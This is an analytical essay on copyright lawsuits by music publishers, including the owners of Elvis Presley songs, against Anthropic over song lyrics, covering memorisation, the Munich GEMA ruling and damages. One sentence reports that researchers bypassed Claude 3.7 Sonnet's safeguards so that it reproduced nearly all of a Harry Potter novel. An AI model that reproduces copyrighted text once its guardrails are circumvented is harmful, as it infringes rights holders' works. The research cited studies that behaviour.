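The allegation about synthetic data challenges Anthropic's denial that it trained any commercial model on the torrented books. If a research model was trained on a pirated songbook and then generated training text for Claude, Claude might have learned from the book indirectly. Proving that would damage Anthropic's credibility, but it might also help the company legally. Chhabria excused Meta's downloads because their eventual purpose was training, and Anthropic could make the same argument about its own.

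Most importantly, the suits cover different songs. Universal and Concord cannot recover damages for a song that belongs only to Warner Chappell, so Warner Chappell has to sue or accept the loss. When one company copies many owners' works in the same way, their complaints are bound to be similar. That similarity is a good reason to coordinate the cases, but it is not a defence to any of them.

### Which judge, and when

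Anthropic had already made a similar argument in March, when it asked Lee to pause the January suit on the grounds that it repeated the "same infringement theories already being litigated" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers’ Second Lawsuit*, 2026). Lee refused an indefinite pause on 24 April, writing that a long stay would probably delay an overall resolution of the related cases (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Concord Music v. Anthropic Stay Order*, 2026). That makes a similar request less promising here, though a short pause until she rules on fair use would be easier to justify.

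It is not clear which judge has the Sony and Warner Chappell case. The day after the filing, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) listed the judge as still to be announced. On 1 September, Daily Journal's *Music publishers accuse Anthropic of pirating lyrics to train Claude* (2026) carried a photograph of Judge Edward M. Chen, which may mean the court had assigned him the case.

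The case could still move to Lee. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a judge with an earlier case can take over a closely related later one, as Lee did with the second Concord case in the court's *Related Case Order* (2026). Three days before Sony and Warner Chappell sued, Anthropic had asked her in its *Admin. Mot. to Consider if Cases Should Be Related* (2026) to consider doing the same with Round Hill's suit. By early December there were no reports of a transfer, stay or motion to dismiss in the Sony and Warner Chappell case.

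## The Round Hill and Reservoir suits, and the evidence reused for Elvis

The independent publisher Round Hill Music sued Anthropic eleven days before Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell did. Round Hill's lawyer, Richard Busch, sued Anthropic again for the publisher Reservoir on 21 October 2026, and for the owners of the Elvis songs two days later. All three of Busch's suits claim infringement, circumvention of access controls and removal of copyright management information. They also share much of their evidence, some of which is unrelated to Presley's songs.

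### Round Hill's 500 songs and Reservoir's 853

Round Hill's lawsuit was the 12th copyright case against Anthropic and the 134th against AI companies in the United States, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic sued again, this time by independent music publisher* (2026). The plaintiffs are Round Hill Music LP and five affiliated companies, which control all or part of 14,364 compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece*. They have listed 500 so far, including "Iris", "Total Eclipse of the Heart" and "I Got You (I Feel Good)". They call the list a "bellwether", a sample that shows how the rest would probably turn out, and plan to add perhaps ten thousand more works.

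At the statutory maximum, damages for the 500 songs would total $75 million. Round Hill says the total could approach or exceed $1 billion, but it would need the maximum award on about 6,667 works to reach $1 billion. Its founder, Josh Gruss, says the company intends to go to trial.

Round Hill also wants to add some of its 16,873 sound recordings to the case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill’s Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*. That would make it the first of the music suits against Anthropic to involve recordings, though it is hard to see how a text model would have used them. The plan fits much better with Round Hill's suit against Suno, filed the same day, because Suno's AI model generates finished songs.

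Reservoir's suit, number 5:26-cv-12308, covers 853 compositions, including songs by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and Madonna, according to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026). The plaintiffs are Reservoir Media Management and two British affiliates. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026) reported that they sued Suno the same day over 1,050 songs, and that in that complaint they multiplied the maximum for each claim by the number of songs. The table uses the same calculation for Busch's three suits against Anthropic.

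| | Round Hill | Reservoir | Elvis owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | 17 August | 21 October | 23 October |
| Songs listed | 500 | 853 | 274 |
| Maximum for infringement | $75 million | $127.95 million | $41.1 million |
| Maximum for circumvention | $1.25 million | $2.13 million | $685,000 |
| Maximum for removed credits | $12.5 million | $21.33 million | $6.85 million |

Busch reused wording as well as claims. Reservoir accused Suno of "copyright infringement at a scale never seen before", and the Elvis owners used the same phrase about Anthropic. Round Hill and Reservoir both want the court to impound or destroy copies held in "training datasets, internal repositories, model weights, and server infrastructure". This reuse is not improper, since each owner will describe the same conduct if Anthropic treated everyone's lyrics alike. Each owner still has to prove what happened to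 its own songs.

Round Hill's complaint includes some material mainly for rhetorical effect. Its fair use section quotes an X post by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, which said that "Illicit, adversarial distillation is IP theft". Heck was responding to a dispute over whether the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, meaning that it trained its own model on Fable's answers. A jury might remember the quotation, but it is little help on fair use, because the accusation against Moonshot concerned covert access to a commercial service, not the copying of published lyrics.

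Round Hill also names ElevenLabs, Soundverse and several other companies as proof that developers can license what they need, though most of these companies work with audio.

### Were Presley's songs in the training data?

The Elvis owners trace their lyrics to Common Crawl and The Pile, among other sources. Their most specific evidence is a collection of YouTube subtitles that, according to Popular AI, contains some of the songs on their list. Reservoir names the same sources and adds Books3 and the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages and scanned books. Round Hill points to music datasets that *The Atlantic* made searchable in June 2026.

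Anyone can search the subtitles, which are part of a dataset called The Pile. In July 2024, Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez confirmed to the investigative site Proof News that the company had used The Pile for Claude. If "All Shook Up" is in the subtitles, the owners can cite its presence there and Anthropic's confirmation to connect the song to Claude. They would still need to learn which models Anthropic trained on The Pile and whether it had filtered out the subtitles first.

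The owners have to rely on inference to show that Anthropic copied songs that are not in the subtitles. In a civil case, they need only show that copying was more likely than not. A famous lyric appears on every large lyrics site and on many fan pages. Given how much of the web Anthropic says it collected, the company is unlikely to have missed "Can't Help Falling in Love". The inference is weaker for the songs Presley sang in his 1960s films, such as "Song of the Shrimp", which few people look up. Reports of the suit do not show how many of the 274 songs are of that kind.

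Even if Anthropic filtered a lyric out before training, the owners could argue that Anthropic had already copied it by downloading the page. The filtering would then matter to fair use and to whether Claude could have learned the song.

Small errors can help identify the source of a text. In 2019 the lyrics site Genius accused Google of displaying lyrics taken from its pages. Genius said it had arranged straight and curly apostrophes in a secret pattern, which then appeared in Google's search results. Similarly, if a caption writer misheard a line of "Return to Sender" and Claude repeated the mistake, the likely source would be the captions or a page copied from them.

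Discovery could replace much of this guesswork. Popular AI lists four kinds of record that would help:

- Acquisition records, such as the logs of Anthropic's crawler, would give the address of each page and the date Anthropic fetched it.
- Dataset snapshots are saved versions of the collected text. The owners' expert could search them for a distinctive line from each of the 274 songs.
- Preprocessing records would show whether Anthropic later removed the page as a duplicate or as junk.
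- Training logs would connect the surviving text to a particular model, and might show how many times the model processed it.

Anthropic will probably object to the cost of searching so much text, and it will want to keep its methods secret. But searching for 274 distinctive lines is a modest request compared with searching for the 20,517 songs in the second Concord case.

### Did Anthropic keep them in a library?

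Round Hill makes the library claim most forcefully. Complete Music Update's *Round Hill joins the AI lawsuit party, targets Suno and Anthropic* (2026) reported its argument that keeping "a permanent stockpile" of copyrighted material for future use fails every factor of the fair-use test because the purpose is "acquisitive rather than transformative". The argument follows Judge Alsup's ruling on pirated books. Round Hill also quotes his remark that the Copyright Act has no "carveout" for AI companies.

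The Elvis owners make the same claim about both torrented books and lyrics scraped from the web. The claim is easier to make for the books, because Alsup has already ruled against Anthropic on its pirated library. To use that ruling, the owners have to show that particular books contained their songs. They could search the pirate libraries' catalogues for Presley's name, as the publishers in the second Concord case did for their own songs.

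No court has decided whether scraped lyrics form a library of this kind. Anthropic could argue that it keeps the text to train the next model. The publishers have alleged that each Claude model is trained from scratch, which would give Anthropic a reason to keep its training data. The owners can answer that a company that always expects to train another model would never have to delete anything.

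The useful evidence would be Anthropic's rules on how long it keeps text, its deletion records, and logs of who opened the files and why. A store of lyrics that engineers used only to build training sets would look like part of the training process. It would be harder for Anthropic to defend if product teams also consulted it for other purposes.

### The rewrites "for a modern audience"

The Elvis owners have the least evidence about Claude's answers. According to Kreps, they allege that Claude has produced infringing versions of "virtually every song from every catalog available on the internet", including theirs. But Popular AI notes that the complaint does not include Claude's answers for each of the 274 works, and none of the press accounts quotes a Presley lyric that Claude produced.

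The owners instead quote Claude's comments on its own output. They say that one of the latest Claude models, when asked to recreate certain songs "for a modern audience", did so and then "admitted" that the results stayed very close to the originals. Its response described them as having the "same structure, same hooks reused with light rewording" and added that this was "edging past 'inspired by'" into reproducing the copyrighted song.

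That conversation was not about Presley. Round Hill's complaint had quoted the same comment two months earlier, and there the songs were three of Round Hill's own. The comment is about forty words long and identical in both complaints. Claude rarely phrases a long answer the same way twice, so both quotations almost certainly come from one conversation. Reservoir also alleges that a recent Claude model reproduces songs when asked to remake them, and Busch may well have used the exchange in that suit too.

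For the Elvis owners, the exchange shows at most that Claude will closely rewrite a well-known song when a user asks. That makes similar rewrites of Presley's songs plausible but doesn't show that Claude produced any.

The comment is even weaker evidence than the rewrites. Claude generates an opinion about its answer the same way it generates the answer, by predicting likely text. It does not look up the original lyric and compare the two. A model that Anthropic has trained to be careful about copyright may generate such a comment whether or not it is justified, and a leading question can easily prompt one. It is also doubtful that the comment counts as an admission, because in court an admission normally comes from the defendant or someone who speaks for it, and Claude is Anthropic's product.

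Even if Claude's description is accurate, it would not establish infringement. In the Ninth Circuit, experts first compare the protected parts of the two works, and a jury then decides whether an ordinary audience would find the works similar overall. Nobody owns the standard form of verses followed by a chorus. Copyright does not usually protect short phrases either, so a hook like "all shook up" may be free to use on its own. It is more likely to protect a distinctive sequence of images or events, or a long enough run of the original words. Finding out whether the rewrites took any of that requires examining the rewrites themselves, because Claude's summary of them is not enough.

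Busch won a difficult case about similarity in 2015, when he persuaded a jury that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". A dissenting appeals judge thought the two songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm. The precedent is less helpful against Claude, because it concerned music and Claude's rewrites are only words. In its 2020 decision on Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", the Ninth Circuit also abandoned its rule that a plaintiff needs less similarity when the defendant clearly had access to the original. Even if the Elvis owners proved that Anthropic had every one of their lyrics, they would still have to show that the rewrites were similar enough to the originals.

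The exchange does give the owners some support for arguing that the guardrails are inadequate and that Anthropic has the means to improve them. If Claude can recognise that a rewrite is too close, Anthropic could presumably build a check that stops it from sending one. The owners would have better evidence if they asked Claude to modernise "Don't Be Cruel" and attached the whole conversation, because Anthropic could not then suggest that the user had pasted in the original lyric.

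The Elvis owners could also obtain Anthropic's records of real conversations through discovery. Searching those records for the 274 titles, like the keyword search in the first Concord case, might turn up users who received Presley lyrics without any lawyer's involvement. After Judge Lee's 4 November dismissal in the second Concord case, the owners have good reason to find examples of their own before Anthropic files a similar motion.

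### "Eleanor Rigby" in the training examples

Round Hill has one piece of evidence about how Anthropic trained its models to respond to requests for lyrics. In 2022 Anthropic published hh-rlhf, a dataset of well over 100,000 pairs of answers from its early models. For each pair, a person marked the better answer. Developers use such choices to train a model to give more answers of the preferred kind.

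Round Hill cites one example in which a user asked for a short story based on the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby". The preferred answer provided a story, while the rejected one referred the user to an article about writing from song lyrics. In another example, the answer to a question about Disney songs quoted "Let It Go". Round Hill concludes that Anthropic "deliberately trained Claude to commit copyright infringement".

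That goes too far. The person marking the answers probably preferred the story because the user had asked for one, and two examples in such a large dataset do not establish a policy. A story based on "Eleanor Rigby" also does not have to copy much of the lyric. Still, the examples fit the argument in the first Concord case that Anthropic trained Claude partly to supply lyrics on request. Thousands of similar choices in Anthropic's unpublished data, if they existed, would be much more persuasive. Round Hill owns neither song, and neither is associated with Presley.

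### How a model memorises a lyric

The Elvis owners also allege that every Claude model contains copies of their songs. Whether that is true depends on how much Claude has memorised.

A hit song's lyrics may appear on hundreds of pages in the training data. Training on each copy adjusts the weights to make the same sequence of words more likely, until the model assigns nearly all the probability to the correct next word at every step. The weights cannot store the whole training set word for word, so most training text has only a general influence on the model.

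Researchers measure memorisation by giving the model the start of a passage and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each correct next token. If the rest of the passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each correct one a probability of 99%, it will produce all 50 about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). At 90% per token, the figure falls to about 0.5%. At 50%, the model would need around a quadrillion attempts, on average, to produce the passage once. If a model often reproduces a long passage without an error, that is therefore strong evidence that it has memorised the passage.

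Short matches are weak evidence that a model was trained on a song. "Can't Help Falling in Love" opens with a line about fools rushing in, which comes from a poem Alexander Pope published in 1711, so a model could complete it without having been trained on the song. A model can also repeat a chorus that has already appeared in the conversation. A fair test would give Claude only the title or the first line and count how much new text it gets right.

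How much models memorise varies greatly from one work to another. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested openly available models on many books. They found that the models had memorised little of most books, but that one of Meta's Llama models had memorised a few very popular ones almost completely. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and two colleagues tested commercial models. After they bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, it produced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel.

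Both results make it credible that Claude can memorise a lyric of two or three hundred words, at least for a hit, but unlikely that it has memorised all 274 songs in the Elvis suit equally well. A refusal to print a lyric does not show that Claude hasn't memorised it, because guardrails may block a lyric that the model could otherwise recite. Outsiders also cannot see the probabilities Claude assigns to the words of a lyric. In discovery, the owners could ask Anthropic to run each song through each model with the filters off, which would show which songs each model has memorised.

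### *GEMA v. OpenAI* in Munich

A German court has already held that memorised lyrics in a model are copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI, accusing it of training GPT-4 and GPT-4o without a licence on the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. ChatGPT had returned large parts of the lyrics in answer to simple questions.

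The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that the models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and that it was irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the memorised words were often close to 100%. The judges compared the songs with ChatGPT's answers and considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

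CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that the court found two separate infringements, one in the model's parameters and one in its answers. The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers. Anthropic argues the opposite in the first Concord case.

OpenAI had relied on an exception in German and EU law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text to find patterns. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court accepted that the exception could cover copies made while preparing training data, but not training the model itself. The court reasoned that a lyric that stays in the finished model no longer serves any analysis.

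GEMA won an injunction, damages, and information about the use of the songs. It lost its claim that answers wrongly attributing altered lyrics to songwriters violated their personality rights (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). In July 2026 the same court also ruled for GEMA against Suno and held that the company must pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). Suno was considering an appeal.

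The English High Court had reached a different result a week before the OpenAI ruling. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the judge held that an image-generating model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the photographs used to train it. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich judges had evidence that the models held particular songs, while the English judge worked on the basis that the model held no copies. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal.

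The Next Web's *Sony Music and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over song lyrics* discusses the Munich decision alongside the American lyrics suits, but no US court has to follow that decision. The judges applied German law, which has no general fair-use defence, and their order on storage covers only computers in Germany. An American judge might find their reasoning about probabilities useful, but their findings concern two OpenAI models and nine songs, so the Elvis owners would need their own evidence about Claude.

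### Would an American court call the weights a copy?

US courts could reach the same conclusion, because the Copyright Act's definition of a copy could cover model weights. The US Copyright Office wrote in 2025 that this depends on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work. In 2024 another judge in the Northern District of California, William Orrick, let artists proceed with a claim that Stability AI's image model contained copies of their pictures. At that early stage of the case, he had to assume their allegations were true.

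Judge Chhabria was less receptive to a broader version of the theory in 2023, when he called it "nonsensical" to treat Meta's Llama models as adaptations of the authors' books. His objection is weaker against a claim limited to songs that a model can recite, because the owners would not need to treat the whole model as a version of "Don't Be Cruel". But the Elvis owners' allegation covers all 274 songs, so the objection applies more strongly to it.

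Even then, Anthropic could argue fair use. Alsup accepted that defence for training, although he assumed that Claude had memorised the authors' books. An American judge could therefore agree with the Munich court that the weights contain a song and still rule for Anthropic.

A ruling that the model weights are themselves infringing copies would matter most to the owners' request for impoundment or destruction. The settlement with the book authors did not affect Anthropic's models. With such a ruling, the owners could ask the court to go further than that settlement, though perhaps for only a few dozen famous songs.

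## What a suit over one singer's catalogue adds

The Elvis suit is the smallest of the seven music suits against Anthropic. The song owners list the fewest songs and seek the lowest maximum damages for infringement. The table compares the suits as they stood in early December 2026, with maximums calculated at $150,000 a song. PayAuthors is the source for the stage of BMG's suit, and Law360 is the source for the stage of the second Concord case.

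| Suit | Songs | Maximum for infringement | Founders sued | Torrenting alleged | Claude's answers shown | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Concord case | 499 | $74.9 million | None | No, Lee refused to add it | Ten in the complaint; later tests covered all 499 | Fair use argued in October, ruling awaited |
| Second Concord case | 714 and 20,517 | $3.08 billion | Amodei and Mann | Yes | None | Some claims dismissed on 4 November, with leave to amend |
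| BMG | 493 | $74 million | None | Yes | Six, from 2023 tests | Hearing on a partial dismissal due 24 February 2027 |
| Round Hill | 500 so far | $75 million | None | Yes | Claude's comment on rewrites of three songs | Anthropic has asked Lee to consider taking the case |
| Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell | "Tens of thousands" | At least $3 billion | Amodei and Mann | Yes | Six songs named | Complaint filed |
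| Reservoir | 853 | $127.95 million | None | Pirated books alleged (Books3) | None reported | Complaint filed |
| Elvis owners | 274 | $41.1 million | None | Yes | The same comment as in Round Hill's suit | Complaint filed |

Richard Busch had already brought all three of the Elvis owners' claims in the same court on behalf of Round Hill and Reservoir, so anything new in their suit has to come from the owners and their songs.

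### A brand company, trusts and small publishers

Kreps called the case one of the first major lawsuits by an artist's estate against an AI company. Legally, though, the owners are in much the same position as any publisher, because they hold shares in songs mostly written by other people, and Presley's fame does not enlarge those shares. Their businesses do differ from Universal's and BMG's, which could matter for the injunction and market harm.

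To get a permanent injunction, the owners must show harm that money cannot repair. Busch wrote in the complaint that they are "deeply protective of these iconic songs". An owner who often turns down offers can argue that no fee would make up for losing control of a song. If the owners had refused to let a fast-food chain rewrite "Don't Be Cruel" for an advert, for instance, that would support the argument. But Authentic Brands makes its money by licensing famous names, so Anthropic could probably find many offers that Authentic Brands had accepted.

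The song owners have one advantage over Universal in arguing market harm. Anthropic quotes Universal's statement to investors that AI was not materially diluting its royalties, but it cannot attribute that statement to a family trust. However, the Concord publishers can name AI companies that have paid them for training licences, and reports of the Elvis suit mention no such deal by the song owners.

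### Trying the case song by song

A court could examine each of the 274 songs. At ten minutes a song, a jury would need about 46 hours, or eight days of six hours each. At the same pace, the 20,517 songs in the second Concord case would take 570 days, so the parties there will have to rely on samples or on computer searches that both sides accept. In the Elvis case, a jury could reach a verdict on every song and award more for some than for others. A jury could do the same for BMG's 493 songs and for the 499 in the first Concord case, which is also three years ahead of the Elvis case.

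Many of the songs are famous, so their lyrics appear on many web pages, which makes it easier to prove that Anthropic copied them and that Claude memorised them. Cover versions add more pages. UB40 had a worldwide hit with "Can't Help Falling in Love" in 1993, and a page of UB40's lyrics contains the same composition. To prove infringement, the owners do not have to show which page Anthropic used.

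For their other claims, the song owners need to show which copy of a song Anthropic took, because that determines whether the company got past a login or removed a songwriter's name. This is harder to establish for a famous song, which may have hundreds of possible sources.

The reverse is true of a little-known film song. Claude may be unable to recite it, but if only three websites publish the lyrics, Anthropic's crawling records could quickly show whether the company visited them. If one of those sites kept its lyrics behind a subscription, that page could be stronger evidence for the access-control claim than any number of open pages with the lyrics to "All Shook Up".

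### Renewals, co-owners and returned rights

The owners must also show that each song is still in copyright and that they own an exclusive right in it. Both are harder to prove for songs from the 1950s and 1960s than for recent ones.

A song published before 1964 lost its US copyright after 28 years unless someone registered a renewal during the last of those years. Songs published from 1964 to 1977 renewed automatically. "Don't Be Cruel", from 1956, should have a renewal registration from about 1984. The dates usually depend on when the sheet music went on sale or when the owner first registered the song, because selling a record before 1978 did not count as publishing the song on it. Publishers are unlikely to have forgotten to renew a hit, so any gaps are probably among the minor songs.

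Shared ownership also affects who can sue. One co-owner can sue without the others, but a company that has only a licence from one co-owner cannot. In *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020), a company sued over a school choir's use of four songs. The Ninth Circuit held that it could not sue over three of them because its rights came from only some of the co-owners. The Elvis owners will need to show that they own their shares outright or hold an exclusive right that every co-owner granted.

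Any co-owner may also grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others, as long as it shares the proceeds. If someone outside the suit owns part of one of the 274 songs, Anthropic could buy a licence from that person and lawfully use the song from then on. The plaintiffs could still claim for past copying.

Songwriters and their heirs can sometimes take rights back as well. If a writer signed a song away before 1978, the Copyright Act lets the writer or the heirs cancel the deal, whatever the contract says, during a five-year period that starts 56 years after the copyright began. They must give between two and ten years' notice. For a song from 1957 the period ran from 2013 to 2018, and for one from 1970 it opened in 2026. If Otis Blackwell's heirs had recovered his share of "All Shook Up", for example, they would hold the right to sue over later copying of that share.

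The dispute over "Can't Help Falling in Love" depended on a similar rule, that heirs can cancel a deal made since 1978 only if the writer made it. Because Hugo Peretti died before the renewal date, the court in New York treated the 1983 deal as his family's, so his daughter could not cancel it.

These complications may help Anthropic less than their number suggests. Courts generally presume that the facts in a timely copyright registration are correct, so Anthropic would need evidence to rebut them. In *Jules Jordan Video v. 144942 Canada* (2010), the Ninth Circuit refused to let an accused infringer challenge a copyright transfer over missing paperwork when both parties to the transfer accepted it. The songs' age also helps the owners in one respect, because statutory damages are generally available only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began, and owners had to register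 pre-1964 songs to renew them. If Anthropic did get ten songs removed from the case, the maximum statutory damages would fall by $1.5 million.

### Which judge will hear the case

At the end of August, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) listed both Concord cases and BMG's under Judge Lee, and the Elvis case could join them. In the Northern District of California, a party that believes a new case is related to an older one must tell the older case's judge. That judge can take the new case if both concern substantially the same parties, property, transaction or event, and if separate judges would probably duplicate work or reach conflicting results. The Elvis owners and their songs are new, but the owners complain about the same data collection by Anthropic. BMG's suit, which Lee already has, also involves different owners and songs from the Concord cases.

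Related cases go before the same judge but keep separate plaintiffs, evidence and verdicts. The Elvis owners could save money by asking for documents that Anthropic has already produced in the first Concord case, and Anthropic's engineers might have to testify only once about how they collected lyrics. But by early December 2026, no one had reported an order relating or staying the Elvis case.

As in the Sony and Warner Chappell case, Anthropic could reasonably ask for a short pause until Lee rules on fair use. The owners would lose some time but avoid paying to argue points that larger publishers have already spent three years on.

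### How far a ruling in the first Concord case would reach

Lee's decision about the 499 songs will not bind the judge in the Elvis case, even if Lee is that judge. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision is not binding precedent "even upon the same judge in a different case". In practice, a judge who has spent months on a question is unlikely to answer it differently when the same company raises the same defence. A different judge would probably read Lee's reasoning closely but could reject it, as Judge Chhabria rejected part of Judge Alsup's. A Ninth Circuit decision would bind all of these judges.

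A separate rule, issue preclusion, could help the Elvis owners but not Anthropic. If Anthropic loses on a point in the first Concord case, the owners can ask the court to stop it from arguing that point again. They can still argue every point themselves if Anthropic wins, because they were not parties to that case. The Supreme Court allowed this use of the rule in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), provided that the point is identical, it was necessary to a final judgment and the result would not be unfair. The Court said the result could be unfair if earlier judgments were inconsistent. Anthropic could point to Alsup's ruling on books, although that case settled before the fair-use question went to a final judgment.

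The effect would also depend on what Lee decides:

- If she holds that Anthropic, not the user, makes the copy when Claude prints a lyric, the reasoning would apply equally to "Return to Sender".
- If she finds that Claude printed the words of "Roar", that would say nothing about any Presley song.
- If she rules on training, much of her reasoning about Anthropic's purpose would carry over, but the Elvis owners could offer their own evidence of market harm.

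### $822,000 or $41.1 million?

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put the payment at about $3,000 a work, before costs and fees, when it approved the authors' settlement. At that rate, 274 songs would bring $822,000, or 2% of the $41.1 million maximum. The court also quoted Alsup's remark that the most common award in copyright cases is $750, the ordinary minimum. At that rate, the songs would bring $205,500.

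The settlement covers only listed books, so the song owners could not have joined it, but its rate gives both sides a figure to bargain over. Settling at that rate would bring the owners $822,000. Ignoring legal costs, that is worth as much as a 2% chance of winning $41.1 million, or a 10% chance of winning $8.22 million, the ordinary maximum. If taking the case through trial cost the owners $3 million, they would need about a 9% chance of winning the full $41.1 million, or about a 46% chance of winning $8.22 million, to do better than settling.

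Busch can spread some of that cost over three suits, and he may be working for a share of the proceeds. The judge can order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees.

The book authors also had advantages that the Elvis owners lack. When Anthropic settled with them, Alsup had already rejected its fair-use defence for the pirated library, and the maximum statutory damages for the 482,460 works on the settlement's list were about $72 billion. A claim limited to 274 songs puts much less pressure on Anthropic to settle.

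Even so, owners have reasons to sue alone. A settlement that pays the same rate for every song pays no more for "Can't Help Falling in Love" than for a forgotten film song. Owners who sue separately can also decide whether to insist on an injunction, and they can bring claims about Claude's answers, which the authors' settlement did not resolve.

Some owners of book copyrights have made the same choice. The publisher of the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* series opted out of the authors' settlement and sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several other AI companies over hundreds of books, according to Bloomberg Law's *'Chicken Soup' Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026). The opt-outs covered only 1,802 works, fewer than 0.4% of those on the settlement's list.

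### What a licence might cost

When judges set statutory damages, they often consider what a licence would have cost, but few AI deals for songs have a public price. Universal has licensed music to Udio and Klay Vision, and the publisher Kobalt made a deal with the audio company ElevenLabs in 2025. None of these companies published a price per song.

A clearer figure comes from a 2024 book deal, in which HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year AI training licence at $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. At $5,000 a song, the 274 songs on the Elvis list would cost $1.37 million. But at 250 words each, their lyrics would total about 68,500 words, fewer than many novels, so Anthropic could argue that the whole list, priced by the word, is worth less than $5,000. The owners could answer that a famous song's value doesn't depend on its length.

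Some music owners want a share of revenue instead of a fixed fee. In 2024 GEMA, the German collecting society, proposed that AI music companies pay 30% of their net income. A revenue share makes some sense for a company that sells generated songs. But Anthropic also earns money when people use Claude to write code and answer business questions, so a court would have to estimate how much of Claude's revenue depended on lyrics, and how much of that depended on Presley's.

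### The stock-market listing

The owners sued on Friday 23 October 2026. Anthropic filed to go public the following Monday, as Fortune reported that month in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...". It listed on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (2026).

No report attributes the timing of the Elvis suit to the listing. In their August complaint, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell did argue that $1.5 billion was too little to deter a company with a "staggering $2-trillion-dollar valuation". Hong identified that figure as Anthropic's target for the listing. Busch's other suits suggest that the timing of the Elvis suit may have had little to do with the listing. He had sued Anthropic for Round Hill in August and for Reservoir two days before the Elvis suit, and both times he also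 sued Suno, which had no part in Anthropic's listing.

Anthropic had little reason to hurry to settle the Elvis suit before selling shares, though a company in that position may pay to end an awkward lawsuit. The base offering raised about $81 billion, roughly 2,000 times the most the owners could win. Anthropic listed while all seven music suits were pending, and its shares rose 17% on the first day, but that rise reflects much more than investors' views on copyright.

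US securities rules require a company to describe its material lawsuits when it sells shares. It can leave out a claim that is mainly for damages if the amount is no more than 10% of its current assets, meaning cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year. Claims that raise largely the same issues count together. On its own, the Elvis suit would exceed 10% only if Anthropic had less than $411 million in current assets. The maximum damages in the seven music suits total at least $6.5 billion, which would exceed 10% if Anthropic had less than $65 billion in current assets. The Elvis suit accounts for less than 1% of that total, so it matters to investors mainly as one more claim of the same kind.

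The third anniversary of the first Concord case, 18 October 2026, could matter more in court. The Elvis owners sued five days after it. Anthropic could argue that the publicity in 2023 should have alerted anyone who owned famous lyrics, and that the three-year limit therefore bars claims over the earliest copying. The owners can reply that they could learn nothing certain about their own songs from a suit over other companies' songs, and that the torrenting came to light later. They also allege that Anthropic made new copies for each new Claude model, and the three years have not run out for recent models.

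## Are fair-use defences wearing thin?

A week after the owners of the Elvis songs sued, Eric Hal Schwartz argued in a TechRadar opinion column, *Anthropic sued for allegedly using 274 Elvis Presley songs in AI training*, that AI companies should "take copyright seriously too, even if that makes their business models more expensive". He accepted that learning patterns from a work is legally different from reproducing its protected expression, but he called that distinction "remarkably convenient" for the industry.

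The rulings only partly support the claim that fair use is losing its force as a defence, which is a separate question from the moral and political one of whether developers ought to pay for training data. Courts have rejected the defence for a pirated library and for a search tool built to compete with the service it was trained on. But the two leading US rulings on training generative models, which produce new text, images or music, favoured the developers.

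### Should AI companies pay for training data?

Developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and a language model needs text as much as any of these. A lyrics site pays to display "Return to Sender", so it seems unfair that a far richer company can copy the same words for free. Some AI companies have shown that they can pay. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reported that Suno had begun training on licensed music after its settlement with Warner Music.

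The law professor Matthew Sag, who defends training as fair use, doubts that licensing can work for a general text model. Sag (2026) argues in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the publicized deals cover a tiny fraction of the text such a model needs. The licence fees may be a smaller obstacle than the cost of distributing them. If a developer paid ten cents for each of 10 billion web pages, the bill would be $1 billion, which the largest companies could afford. But finding and paying the owner of each page would cost much more than the ten-cent fee.

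This objection is weaker for songs. Sag accepts that licensing can work for millions of rights, citing ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers when others perform their music. LyricFind and Musixmatch already license lyrics in bulk. A developer could therefore license most well-known lyrics through a few companies, though less organised rights holders, such as the owners of forum posts, would still get nothing.

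Payment would not always reach the people who wrote the songs. Authentic Brands bought its Presley rights decades after most of the songs came out, and paying it now cannot encourage the writing of songs that already exist, such as Otis Blackwell's "Don't Be Cruel". The argument that payment encourages new work is more convincing for songwriters who are still trying to make a living.

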